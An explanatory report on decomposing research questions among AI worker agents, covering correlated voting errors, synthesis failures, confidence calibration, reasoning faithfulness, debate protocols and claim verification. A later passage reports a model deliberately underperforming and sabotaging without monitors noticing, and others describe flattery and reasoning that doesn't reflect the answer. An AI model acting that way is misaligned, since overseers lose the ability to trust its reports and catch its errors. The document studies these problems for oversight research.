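*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. The best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote among 15 models got only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

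Weaker models in the group may have lowered the vote's score, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. If errors were independent, 15 voters that were each right only 70% of the time would reach a correct majority about 95% of the time.

Researchers often express the effect of shared errors as a number of effective votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

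*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.3, eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem are worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) reports that with ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The number of effective votes never exceeds 1/ρ, however many voters a system adds.

The formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies, which isn't quite the same as how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* also proves that a large enough group still reaches the right answer if shared causes, such as a misleading question, never make most of its members wrong.

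Suppose one sub-question in 20 leads workers to a misleading page, and each worker then answers wrongly 90% of the time. Each worker is right about 94% of the time on the other sub-questions, so average accuracy is still about 90%. Voting with k = 3 now gets about 95% of the sub-questions right, instead of 99.9%. If the misleading pages affect sub-questions independently, the chance that all five sub-answers are right falls from 99.3% to 77%. Raising k hardly helps, because extra votes on the sub-questions with misleading pages make the wrong answer more likely to win.

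*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. When voters share errors, some error can remain however many voters are added. The fitted model can still help a designer choose how many votes to require when one kind of mistake does more harm than another. For example, a family that would lose its deposit by choosing an unsuitable school might want more than a simple majority in favor of a school before accepting it.

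*Model Capability Dominates* found that giving each voter a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't solve the problem of correlated errors in competition mathematics. For research questions, sending workers to different sources may be more useful, because three workers that read the same wrong page will probably agree whatever strategy they use.

### How well lead agents combine reports

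When a model writes the synthesis, the result also depends on how well it combines the sub-answers. Gao and colleagues tested this in SwarmBench, which contains 400 samples divided equally among eight tasks. Combining is the main difficulty in two of these tasks. One is to write a long survey article from the workers' drafts, and the other is to fill in a table with facts from the web.

A language model read the run records and scored each lead agent from 0 to 100 on splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Lead agents scored lowest overall on combining. They had particular trouble with it on the survey and table tasks, and weaker models tended to do especially badly.

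This ranking is plausible but approximate. The judge's scores for combining correlated at about 0.73 with a human annotator's scores. The judge also had to infer the quality of combining from what the lead agent did next, because combining doesn't appear in the record as a separate action.

SwarmBench doesn't show that splitting a question works better than giving it to one strong agent. The lead agent couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and the system hid part of the material from it. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 as a lead agent, about twice the best single agent's 24.4, but the single agents were the smaller models that served as workers, and Gao and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 alone.

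A smaller experiment makes a fairer comparison. On the survey articles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 alone, 40.5 when it led a group of workers, and 31.3 when it worked alone but could keep revising until it had cost as much as the group. The group also did better at equal cost on two of the experiment's other three tasks. But the group could use five other models as workers, so some of its advantage may come from those models rather than from splitting the work.

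Gao and colleagues also compared splitting with two ways of repeating the whole task:

| Method | Many long documents | Causes of software failures | Survey articles | Tables from web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5-mini agent | 18.2 | 1.0 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Best of several GPT-5-mini attempts | 20.7 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Vote among six small models | 34.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.4 leading workers | 48.8 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |

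Voting among the six models did better than the best single model on every task except finding the causes of software failures. So different models can make different enough mistakes for voting to help, even though many of their errors overlap. We would expect voting not to help on the software task, because every voter is nearly always wrong there. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because GPT-5.4 is much stronger than the voters.

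Notes from earlier runs on good workflows, small tricks and the strengths of each worker raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles and from 38.7 to 41.6 on tables. The earlier runs were also on SwarmBench, so some of the gain may be specific to its tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received notes from the other tasks, its score on tables fell from 19.1 to between 11.4 and 18.5.

### Details that only one worker reports

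Suppose the Porto worker reports that a school requires a deposit by March, and no other report mentions deposits. The lead agent may write a fluent comparison of rents, fees and places that leaves out the deadline, and the parent won't notice that anything is missing.

*AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents preserve such details in software and data tasks by putting a unique identifier in one agent's material and checking whether later agents repeated it exactly. With four small models, agents that merged several reports lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as agents in a simple chain. In many of these failures, the identifier appeared in one of the incoming reports but not in the merged answer.

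Mazumder and colleagues attribute the loss to competition between reports, as the number of reports didn't explain the difference. In one of their examples, one agent passes on a verified software image and another specifies a different one. The merging agent produces a complete configuration using the second image, without indicating that it dropped the first.

Exact identifiers are easier to track than ordinary facts, but the test counts a correct paraphrase as a loss, so it could exaggerate the problem for research reports. Mazumder and colleagues suggest making the merging agent restate every constraint before it writes, though they haven't tested this. A lead agent could similarly list each worker's warnings separately from its findings.

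### Conflicting sources

A synthesis can also give a false statement too much influence. In another of Mazumder and colleagues' tests, one agent started with a false claim, which influenced about 18% of later responses with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

The false statement can also come from the web. *DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents with a single plausible document that contradicted the other evidence. Agents often adopted its false conclusion on tasks they had previously solved, even though the available records still contained enough information to reach the right answer. This happened with different models and agent designs.

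Decomposition might limit the damage if only one worker sees the false document and the others find evidence against it. But if the question is split by city, no other worker can contradict the Lyon worker, so the lead agent needs either a second worker on Lyon or enough of the original evidence to check the claim itself.

A model can be instructed to treat conflicts more carefully, as in a *ConflictScore* (2026) prompt to attribute claims to their documents, acknowledge conflicts and hedge when evidence is partial. For the family, this might produce "The school's website gives a minimum age of eleven, but a 2024 directory gives eight." The parent would then know to call the school, whereas a confident statement that it takes children from eight would give them no reason to.

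Readers also need to know how much of each source the system read. MuninAI's design calls for a note at each citation where the system read only the abstract. Without these notes, a report could cite 100 sources, 70 of them read only as abstracts, and look much better supported than it is.

### How doubts disappear

Suppose the Lyon worker finds a school with two campuses, can't tell which one has places, and picks the more likely one. If it reports only its choice, the lead agent has no reason to check it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a failure of the handoff, where a polished answer hides doubts that should have prompted a more careful check.

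Adding a confidence score only partly solves this. If the worker reports that it is 70% sure, the lead agent can't tell whether the doubt concerns the campus, the age limit or the number of places. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that agents can pass on a score but lose the information about what it applies to. *LProp* (2026) points out that a bare score also omits the alternatives a later agent would need to revise the answer. But passing on every detail gives each agent more to read. A sentence or two might be enough here: "The places are probably at the northern campus, but they may be at the southern one, which is an hour from the flats."

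The scores themselves may be unreliable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's confidence was higher than its success rate on all five benchmarks, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Asking for more elaborate reports of uncertainty also slightly lowered the success rate, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate, averaged over five models.

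A model can learn to give better confidence scores. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3-8B agents to produce calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. In one design, the first agent answered a sub-question and the second used its report to answer the original multi-hop question. In the other, two agents answered the same sub-question and a third combined their reports. The table gives the share of correct answers.

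| System | One report | Two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained single agent, no split | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Group trained without confidence scores | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Group trained with confidence scores | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Same group, scores hidden in the test | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Same group, random scores in the test | 49.3% | 54.8% |

With one report and no confidence score, the group did worse than a single agent, probably because the second agent couldn't tell which reports to trust. With calibrated scores, the group beat the single agent by 8.5 points. When the first agent's confidence was low, the second agent tended to search more before answering.

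When Fan and colleagues hid the scores, performance fell partly because they had trained the second agent to expect a score. The comparison with the group trained without scores is fairer, and it shows gains of 11.5 and 6.7 points.

An inaccurate confidence score can be worse than none. When Fan and colleagues removed the part of training that most improved calibration, the design with two reports scored 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the group that passed no confidence scores. Weighting answers by an ordinary model's stated confidence may therefore make the result worse.

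Even a good score detects only some kinds of error. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses uncertainty to steer a lead agent and finds that the benefit depends on whether uncertainty can detect the task's most common kind of failure. A worker can report uncertainty when it is undecided between two campuses, but it may be confident after reading one convincing but false page.

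### Checking sub-answers before combining them

PANINI-DR checks claims against their sources before aggregation, and Anthropic does so afterward. These checks can catch claims that the sources don't support, but they aren't designed to catch false claims that a worker reports accurately from a source. To catch those, *DRNoise* recommends comparing direct claims with the underlying records.

A checker may also share the worker's mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Using a small, cheap model to check a stronger worker could therefore introduce errors.

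Fan and colleagues found that adding a reviewer can improve scores very little. On mathematics problems, a trained single agent scored 72.8%, and adding a trained reviewer raised the score only to 72.9%. On logic problems, the reviewer raised the score from 71.5% to 73.9%. When the agents also learned to pass on calibrated confidence, the scores rose to 78.7% on mathematics and 76.6% on logic.

They also tried sending some finished answers to multi-hop questions through the system again for another round of searching:

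| Answers rechecked | Change with one report | Change with two reports |
|---|---|---|
| The 20% with the lowest confidence | +0.74 points | +0.66 points |
| A random 20% | −0.17 points | +0.09 points |

Choosing the least confident answers to recheck was clearly better, because extra searching sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. But in the design with one report, the system gained only one correct answer for every 27 it rechecked. The arithmetic above assumed a check that repairs half the errors, which would have to be far more effective.

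Checking the reasoning behind an answer might be more promising than producing another answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for this approach because counting votes can reproduce a shared bias when errors are correlated. An audit could favour one worker with good evidence over four that repeat the same mistake. Unlike a vote, however, it requires workers to pass on their reasoning and evidence as well as their answers.

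Checks also take time and money. In the earlier example, where six workers finished in 12 minutes, a one-minute check after each worker would lengthen the wait only to 13 minutes, because the checks can run in parallel. But the checks would add six minutes of total work, plus more whenever a worker had to search again.

A system can reduce this work by checking only the sub-answers that could change the result. If the flats near the only suitable school in Lyon cost well over 1,500 euros, checking the school's age limit again doesn't help the family. If Porto is the only city that seems to meet both conditions, it makes sense to check carefully that its school has a place for next August.

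## Whether decomposed answers show the reasoning that produced them

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Anyone who supervises a system by reading its steps relies on faithfulness, but a model can write sensible and even true reasons that had little to do with its choice. If the system recommends Porto "because its rents are low and its school has places", the family will probably assume that it chose Porto for those reasons, even if other factors determined the choice.

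Two studies from 2023 found different ways a model's reasoning can be unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues found that models often kept the same answer after the researchers cut their reasoning short or added mistakes to it, so the models can't have relied on it much. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calls these problems "biased reasoning" and "ignored reasoning" and tests whether splitting a question reduces them.

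Splitting might help because a worker can't be influenced by text it hasn't read. Suppose the parent adds, "I think it should be Porto, but tell me what you find." A single agent reads this before its first search. It might then look harder for faults in Lyon than in Porto, without saying so in its report. A worker that only has to find out which ages a school in Lyon takes doesn't know that anyone prefers Porto, so it can't slant its answer toward that preference. This is a reason not to send every worker the parent's exact words.

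### Three ways to reason about one question

Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. It answered multiple-choice questions in three ways:

- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose, then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes a sub-question, answers it and writes the next, all in one context.
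- **Factored decomposition:** the model answers each sub-question in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question.

Factored decomposition is close to a lead agent with workers, except that one model plays every role and has no tools. It goes like this:

1. The model reads the question and lists sub-questions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. Fresh copies answer the sub-questions that don't depend on any others.
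3. The model puts these answers into the remaining sub-questions, edits or drops some, and repeats the process until it has what it needs.
4. The model reads the original question with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and picks an option.

The questions came from four sets, with 300 from each. HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, and only those with yes-or-no answers were used, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. StrategyQA has questions whose steps the reader must work out. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including a baseline in which the model saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning.

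| Question set | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Split, one context | Split, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Splitting the question within one context barely reduced performance, but answering the sub-questions in separate contexts removed about two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. On the science questions, using separate contexts was worse than using no reasoning. Some of the loss probably came from sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes detected that a sub-question had gone unanswered, repeated it in much the same words, and again got no answer.

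### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

Nobody can directly check what determined a model's answer, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model needs only the first third of its reasoning to reach the answer it gives with its full reasoning, the rest probably didn't matter. They plotted how often the two answers matched for each amount of reasoning, and scored each method by the area above the curve. A higher score means the model needed more of its reasoning.

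Another test used corrupted reasoning. A separate instance of the same model put a mistake into one step and rewrote everything after it. The original instance then answered from the corrupted version. If its answer didn't change, it may have been ignoring the reasoning.

The other two tests added a bias. In one, the correct option in every worked example was "A", and the researchers looked at questions where "A" was wrong. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer but asked for the model's opinion. The researchers read samples of the reasoning and found essentially no mention of either bias, so a fall in accuracy would mean something unstated had affected the answer.

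| Test | Chain of thought | Split, one context | Split, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy, examples all "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Change in accuracy, user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Separate contexts did best on all four tests, though the 2.1-point gain is probably noise. The test in the last row is closest to the case of the parent who already favours Porto. There, splitting the question within one context made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion than ordinary reasoning did, so the protection came from separating the contexts, not from writing sub-questions. In the mistake test, by contrast, most of the increase appeared once the model wrote sub-questions, even in one context.

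If the final answer depends on the sub-answers, a wrong sub-answer is more likely to make it wrong. Someone auditing the steps would want this dependence, but a user who only needs the correct answer might prefer a model that detects the mistake and disregards it.

Even with separate contexts, the model's answers often did not reflect its stated reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, but the answer changed in only a third of the corrupted samples. So in roughly half or more of the samples with such errors, the answer stayed the same even though the stated reasoning no longer supported it.

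Answering sub-questions in separate contexts reduced flattery, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count this as better faithfulness. On questions where users describe their own views first, the model disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time with separate contexts and about 5% with the other two methods. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree about half the time. The model openly reasoned about what the user would want to hear, so the flattery was already visible in its reasoning. Splitting seems to have reduced it mainly because the model was bad at writing sub-questions that would reveal the user's views.

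### Where bias can still get in

Factored decomposition shields only the sub-answers from the user's suggestion. The model still reads the suggestion when it writes the sub-questions and again when it picks an answer. A lead agent that favours Porto could bias the result by asking about Porto's attractions and Lyon's drawbacks, even if every worker answered honestly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also note that the model can ignore sub-answers that don't fit its biases in the final step. They expected this to do less harm than bias in the reasoning itself, but accuracy still fell by 9.2 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some cases the sub-answers supported several options, and the model chose one without explaining why.

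A developer could use the same idea to test a research system. Suppose the lead agent recommends Porto and cites a rent of 1,300 euros. The developer changes the figure in the Porto worker's report to 1,900, well over the family's limit, and reruns only the final step. If the lead agent still recommends Porto, the low rent probably wasn't the reason. The test takes little compute because no worker has to repeat its research, but it tests only how the lead agent used the reports, not why it asked for them.

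The evidence comes from one model and four sets of fairly simple questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought several fairly independent tests supported their conclusion, but accepted that better tools for studying a model's internal workings could overturn it. They also didn't know whether training a model to split questions would prevent the loss of accuracy.

### Reasoning models since 2023

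No one seems to have published a replication of the 2023 experiment that uses reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which studies how faithful these models' reasoning is, cites the experiment as earlier work. It also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison tested only hints from a user, on one set of questions. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that when reasoning models relied on a hint, their written reasoning disclosed this less than 20% of the time.

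It's hard to guess how a replication would turn out. A newer model can probably write sub-questions that make sense on their own, which would reduce the loss of accuracy. But it may also answer easy questions so well that it hardly needs the sub-answers, so a replication would need questions hard enough for the reasoning to matter.

Knowing which steps the model relied on would also help. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that many tests treat the reasoning as a whole, and proposes a measure that can be calculated by adding up the contributions of single steps. For a split question, such a measure might show that the answer depended almost entirely on the Porto report, even though the text discusses all three cities at equal length.

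A model's reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage too. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning.

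This makes separate contexts somewhat more attractive, because they limit the information a worker can use instead of relying on what it writes. But they don't make the worker's thinking easier to read, and the lead agent usually receives only the short sub-answer.

### When no single step looks wrong

Even when every step is faithful and a person can read all of them, the obfuscated arguments problem remains. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported this problem in tests of debate as a way of supervising AI. Two debaters defend different answers and break their claims into smaller ones until a human judge can decide a single small claim. This was meant to ensure that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

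They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number X and claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one claim must be false. But reliably identifying the false one would amount to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. If the honest debater picks a claim at random, the dishonest one can split the range it covers in two and continue the same way.

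Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried by their debates about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. To do this, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats the process. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything, without needing to know which ones are false.

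Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out 20 to 30 claims in two honest arguments about physics, and much of each tree was still unexpanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a small claim. Checking a few steps at random is not a reliable way to tell whether an argument is sound. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 of them finds it only 2% of the time.

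An experienced physicist may know the answer to a problem through intuition built on hundreds of similar ones. To convince a judge, she has to construct a long argument from simple steps, which isn't how she reached her answer. A decomposed argument may therefore not show the reasoning behind an answer, even when the answer is right and the person giving it is honest.

A similar problem can arise by accident in an ordinary research system, which has no dishonest debater, if the lead agent writes sub-questions that its workers can't answer reliably. Each sub-answer then looks reasonable, and a person who checks a few of them learns little about the rest.

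### A debate with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. A round goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
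2. She breaks the claim into subclaims that are supposed to establish it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains or loses points according to whether Bob's new probabilities fit his earlier estimate.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly.

Let p be Bob's estimate for the current claim. Let s be +1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. The referee draws a set of sub-answers at random from Bob's probabilities. Let z be 1 if they establish the claim and 0 if they don't. Alice's reward for the round, which Bob loses, is:

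w · s · (z − p)

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a 70% chance, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 40%. If Alice has called his estimate too high, she gains 0.3w on average, where w is a weight that grows each round. She also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's opening estimate matches her answer.

Now suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both players know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can consistently give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a 0% chance. Alice picks a subclaim and says Bob's 90% is too low. If the judge then decides that subclaim, she gains 0.1w nine times out of ten and loses 0.9w the tenth time. Her average gain is zero because she has hidden the flaw even from herself.

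Honest arguments have to meet two conditions for Alice to win reliably. She must know the answer to every subclaim, and the argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing. The examples below show how much this varies:

- Two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 1 / 0.25 = 4.
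- An argument has ten steps, all of which must be right. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and exactly one always is, the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 10.

With d rounds, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they get a useful training signal. Five rounds therefore require about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10. The family's choice involves both kinds of argument. Several independent listings can support a claim about rents, so one bad listing does little harm. But a city is suitable only if the school takes the daughter's age group and has a place for her, and there is an affordable flat nearby. A mistake about any of these is enough to ruin the recommendation.

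If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward low even when her argument is unstable. But the method also rejects true answers that she can defend only with an unstable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. The guarantee applies only to average rewards, so an individual debate may still end in the wrong verdict.

The proof shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so developers can't follow it to build him. They would have to hope that training produces something similar. The bound on his size also grows with 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, a factor of about a billion when q is ten, so each claim must split into only a few parts.

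The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error, caused by how that version defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and have since joined as authors. The July 2026 version uses the definition above. How well the method works with real language models is still an open question.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post about the original version, Barnes praised the mathematics but doubted that it changes much in practice. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. She had wanted a way to distinguish a long, delicate but honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a method that rejects both doesn't distinguish them. Irving agreed that the field needs more experiments with people. In the same discussion, he explained that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model,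 she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The correction is a good reason to be cautious about the details, but estimating where the flaw might be, rather than having to find it, seems valuable. A person checking a decomposed answer could likewise use the workers' confidence scores to estimate where it might be wrong.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

People also split up a model's finished answer to check it. Software breaks the text into claims, finds evidence for each, checks each one separately and combines the results. This tests whether the answer is true, which is easier to establish than whether the stated reasons produced it.

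Judging a compound claim as a whole can hide a false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts the third, the support can outweigh the contradiction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found such errors when its model accepted a multi-part statement on partial evidence without splitting it.

Splitting solves the problem only if the verdicts are combined sensibly. A majority vote would approve the same claim again, by two parts to one. *CREDENCE* is unclear about which rule it uses. In one place it describes a majority vote, and in another a rule that rejects the whole claim if any part is false.

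Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combined the claims' scores using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Three claims scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25, so the text fails. With nineteen claims scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1, the mean is 0.64 and the text passes. A long report can therefore pass with one false claim in it, even though the software checked that claim separately and scored it correctly.

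They compared three ways of splitting text (VeriScore, Wice and FactScore) with no splitting. WICE is a set of single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM contains longer answers from ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50.

| Texts and checker | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
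| WICE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WICE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting tended to improve results for weak checkers and longer texts, and to worsen them for strong checkers and short texts. The gains were at most about two points, while the losses reached nearly nine. AlignScore was close to guessing on WICE with or without splitting, so its improvement has little practical value. Measured by F1 instead, MiniCheck improved on FELM from 48 to about 68 with each method.

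Hu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, which helps weak checkers most, but each extra claim adds another chance of retrieving the wrong evidence or distorting the text. FactScore split the FELM answers into an average of 8.7 claims, compared with 5.1 for VeriScore, and often cut simple facts into redundant or ambiguous fragments. VeriScore kept only claims it classified as verifiable and tended to leave out context.

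One text in the study was about problems with the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. FactScore produced the claim that "one factor" is performance in combat, which leaves unclear what it is a factor in. VeriScore dropped the sentence about what the aircraft's success depends on. Other common errors were losing a causal link or comparison between two facts, or changing the original meaning.

Bad splits can be partly repaired. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for such errors and revise the claims, FactScore's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the result without splitting. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about veterinary medicine, had few bad splits. A manual check of 120 passages found problems in 11, mostly minor, and correcting the incompletely split ones hardly changed the scores. The check found no omissions, which were one of the main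 dangers in Hu and colleagues' study.

The results elsewhere are also mixed:

- *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper behind the checker in the table, found no consistent benefit from splitting, at two to four times the cost.
- Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that handwritten rules for splitting often produce claims of a size that doesn't suit the checker.
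- *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made checking worse, mainly because some of the questions led the model off to side issues.

Matching each sub-claim with its own evidence may matter more than how the claim is split. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared giving each sub-claim separate evidence with repeating the whole claim's evidence for every sub-claim. On the PHEMEPlus claims, separate evidence raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points, while repeated evidence made almost no difference. On another set of claims, unlabelled sub-claims with repeated evidence lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points. A research system has an advantage here if its workers return the passages that support their sub-answers, as PANINI-DR's do.

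### True parts and a misleading whole

Suppose the report says that a Porto school takes nine-year-olds, has a place in August and is near flats at 1,300 euros. A claim-by-claim checker could correctly approve all three statements even if the recommendation is bad because the school's fees are far more than the family can afford. The checker would also approve the report if the lead agent had chosen Porto only because the parent liked it.

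Similarly, in Barnes and Christiano's debates, a dishonest debater could make several correct claims that together gave a false impression, and the rules forced the honest debater to challenge just one of them. Barnes and Christiano added a question, which either side could dispute, about which answer was better given everything said in that round. More generally, a harmful aim may not be visible in any single sub-question, so the sub-questions also need to be checked together.

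In the family's case, a second model could choose a city from the original question and all the workers' reports, without seeing the parent's remark about Porto or the lead agent's recommendation. If it chose Valencia, the lead agent would have to explain the difference. This could expose a recommendation that the reports don't support, but if no worker had looked up school fees, both models could still agree on Porto.
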